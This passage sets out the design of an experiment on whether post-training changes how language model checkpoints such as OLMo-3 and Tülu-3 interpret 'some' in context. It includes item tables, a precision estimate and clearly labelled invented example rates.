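Ten checkpoints would be enough for a first experiment. Four are the successive stages of OLMo-3-7B in the first table, and two are the versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The other four are the Llama 3.1 base model and the three stages of Tülu-3-8B. All ten receive the same plain-text prompt with thinking off. The experimenter can repeat the test in each assistant's usual chat format, since that is how people use it, but should keep those results separate.

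The items are 120 scenes like the one with Dana and the software tests, each in three contexts. In the supporting context, Dana has read all the results and a colleague asks, "Can we release?" In the main non-supporting context, she has also read all the results, but the colleague asks, "Is the test program working again?" In the third, the colleague asks about the release, but Dana has read only half the results.

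| Dana's reply | Contexts | Items per checkpoint | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some of the tests passed" | All three | 720 | Measures the implicature |
| "Only some of the tests passed" | All three | 720 | Should give "not all" every time |
| "All of the tests passed" | The two with full results | 480 | Should never give "not all" |
| "I've been looking at the results" | All three | 720 | Detects prior beliefs and answer bias |
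| "Some of the tests passed. In fact, all of them did" | Supporting only | 240 | Tests cancellation |

The 2,880 items include both directions of the question from the earlier test design. Presenting the options in both orders doubles them to 5,760 per checkpoint, or 57,600 for all ten. This is manageable because each item requires only the probabilities of two answers. $R_t$ is the average probability of the enriched answer. People should answer the same questions so that the experimenter knows what gap to expect.

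Precision depends mostly on the number of scenes. If the change in the gap varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the margin of error on the average change is about six points with 120 scenes and 13 with 26.

The following rates are invented. They show how often five models give the enriched reading before and after a stage of fine-tuning, first in a context that supports the implicature and then in one that does not. People are assumed to give that reading 76% of the time in the supporting context and 44% in the other, a gap of 32 points.

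| Invented model | Base | After fine-tuning | Change in average rate | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% / 84% | 84% / 48% | −20 | +32 |
| 2 | 78% / 44% | 80% / 46% | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | 76% / 40% | 42% / 6% | −34 | 0 |
| 4 | 76% / 40% | 25% / 23% | −34 | −34 |
| 5 | 76% / 40% | 96% / 90% | +35 | −30 |

Before fine-tuning, model 1 infers "not all" even when "not all" is irrelevant. This is consistent with a default, as long as the model drops the inference after "In fact, all of them did." After fine-tuning, the model responds to context. It may have learned to withdraw the inference or to avoid drawing it, and we can't tell which from its final answers. If the later checkpoint writes thinking traces, the experimenter can test this by forcing early answers, as in the previous section.

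Model 2 fits the context-driven account and was already sensitive to context before post-training. The third context is a further check, because the rate should also fall when Dana has read only half the results.

The average rate falls by 34 points in both Model 3 and Model 4, about as much as it did for OLMo-3 in Kou and colleagues' results, but the average alone doesn't show that the two models changed in different ways. Model 3 now needs stronger support before it infers "not all", though the question affects its reading as much as before. Model 4 now defaults to the literal reading and hardly responds to the question. Model 5 shows what could happen if training rewarded only enriched readings. It would do very well on a test made up of supporting contexts, but it infers "not all" far too often in the context that doesn't support it.

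A gap in percentage points can shrink simply because both rates approach zero. If the rates of enriched answers fall from 70% and 30% to 10% and 2%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 8, but the odds of an enriched answer are still about 5.4 times as high in the supporting context. The experimenter should also report the change in this odds ratio, and conclude that a model has become less sensitive to context only if both measures decline.

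If the gap changes during a stage, the next step is to find out which part of the training caused the change. Ettinger and colleagues released OLMo-3's training data, so an experimenter could fine-tune the base model twice on equal amounts of it, once with the mathematical reasoning traces and once with other traces in their place. If the gap shrank only when the mathematical traces were included, that would be good evidence that training on mathematics makes the model less responsive to context when it interprets "some".
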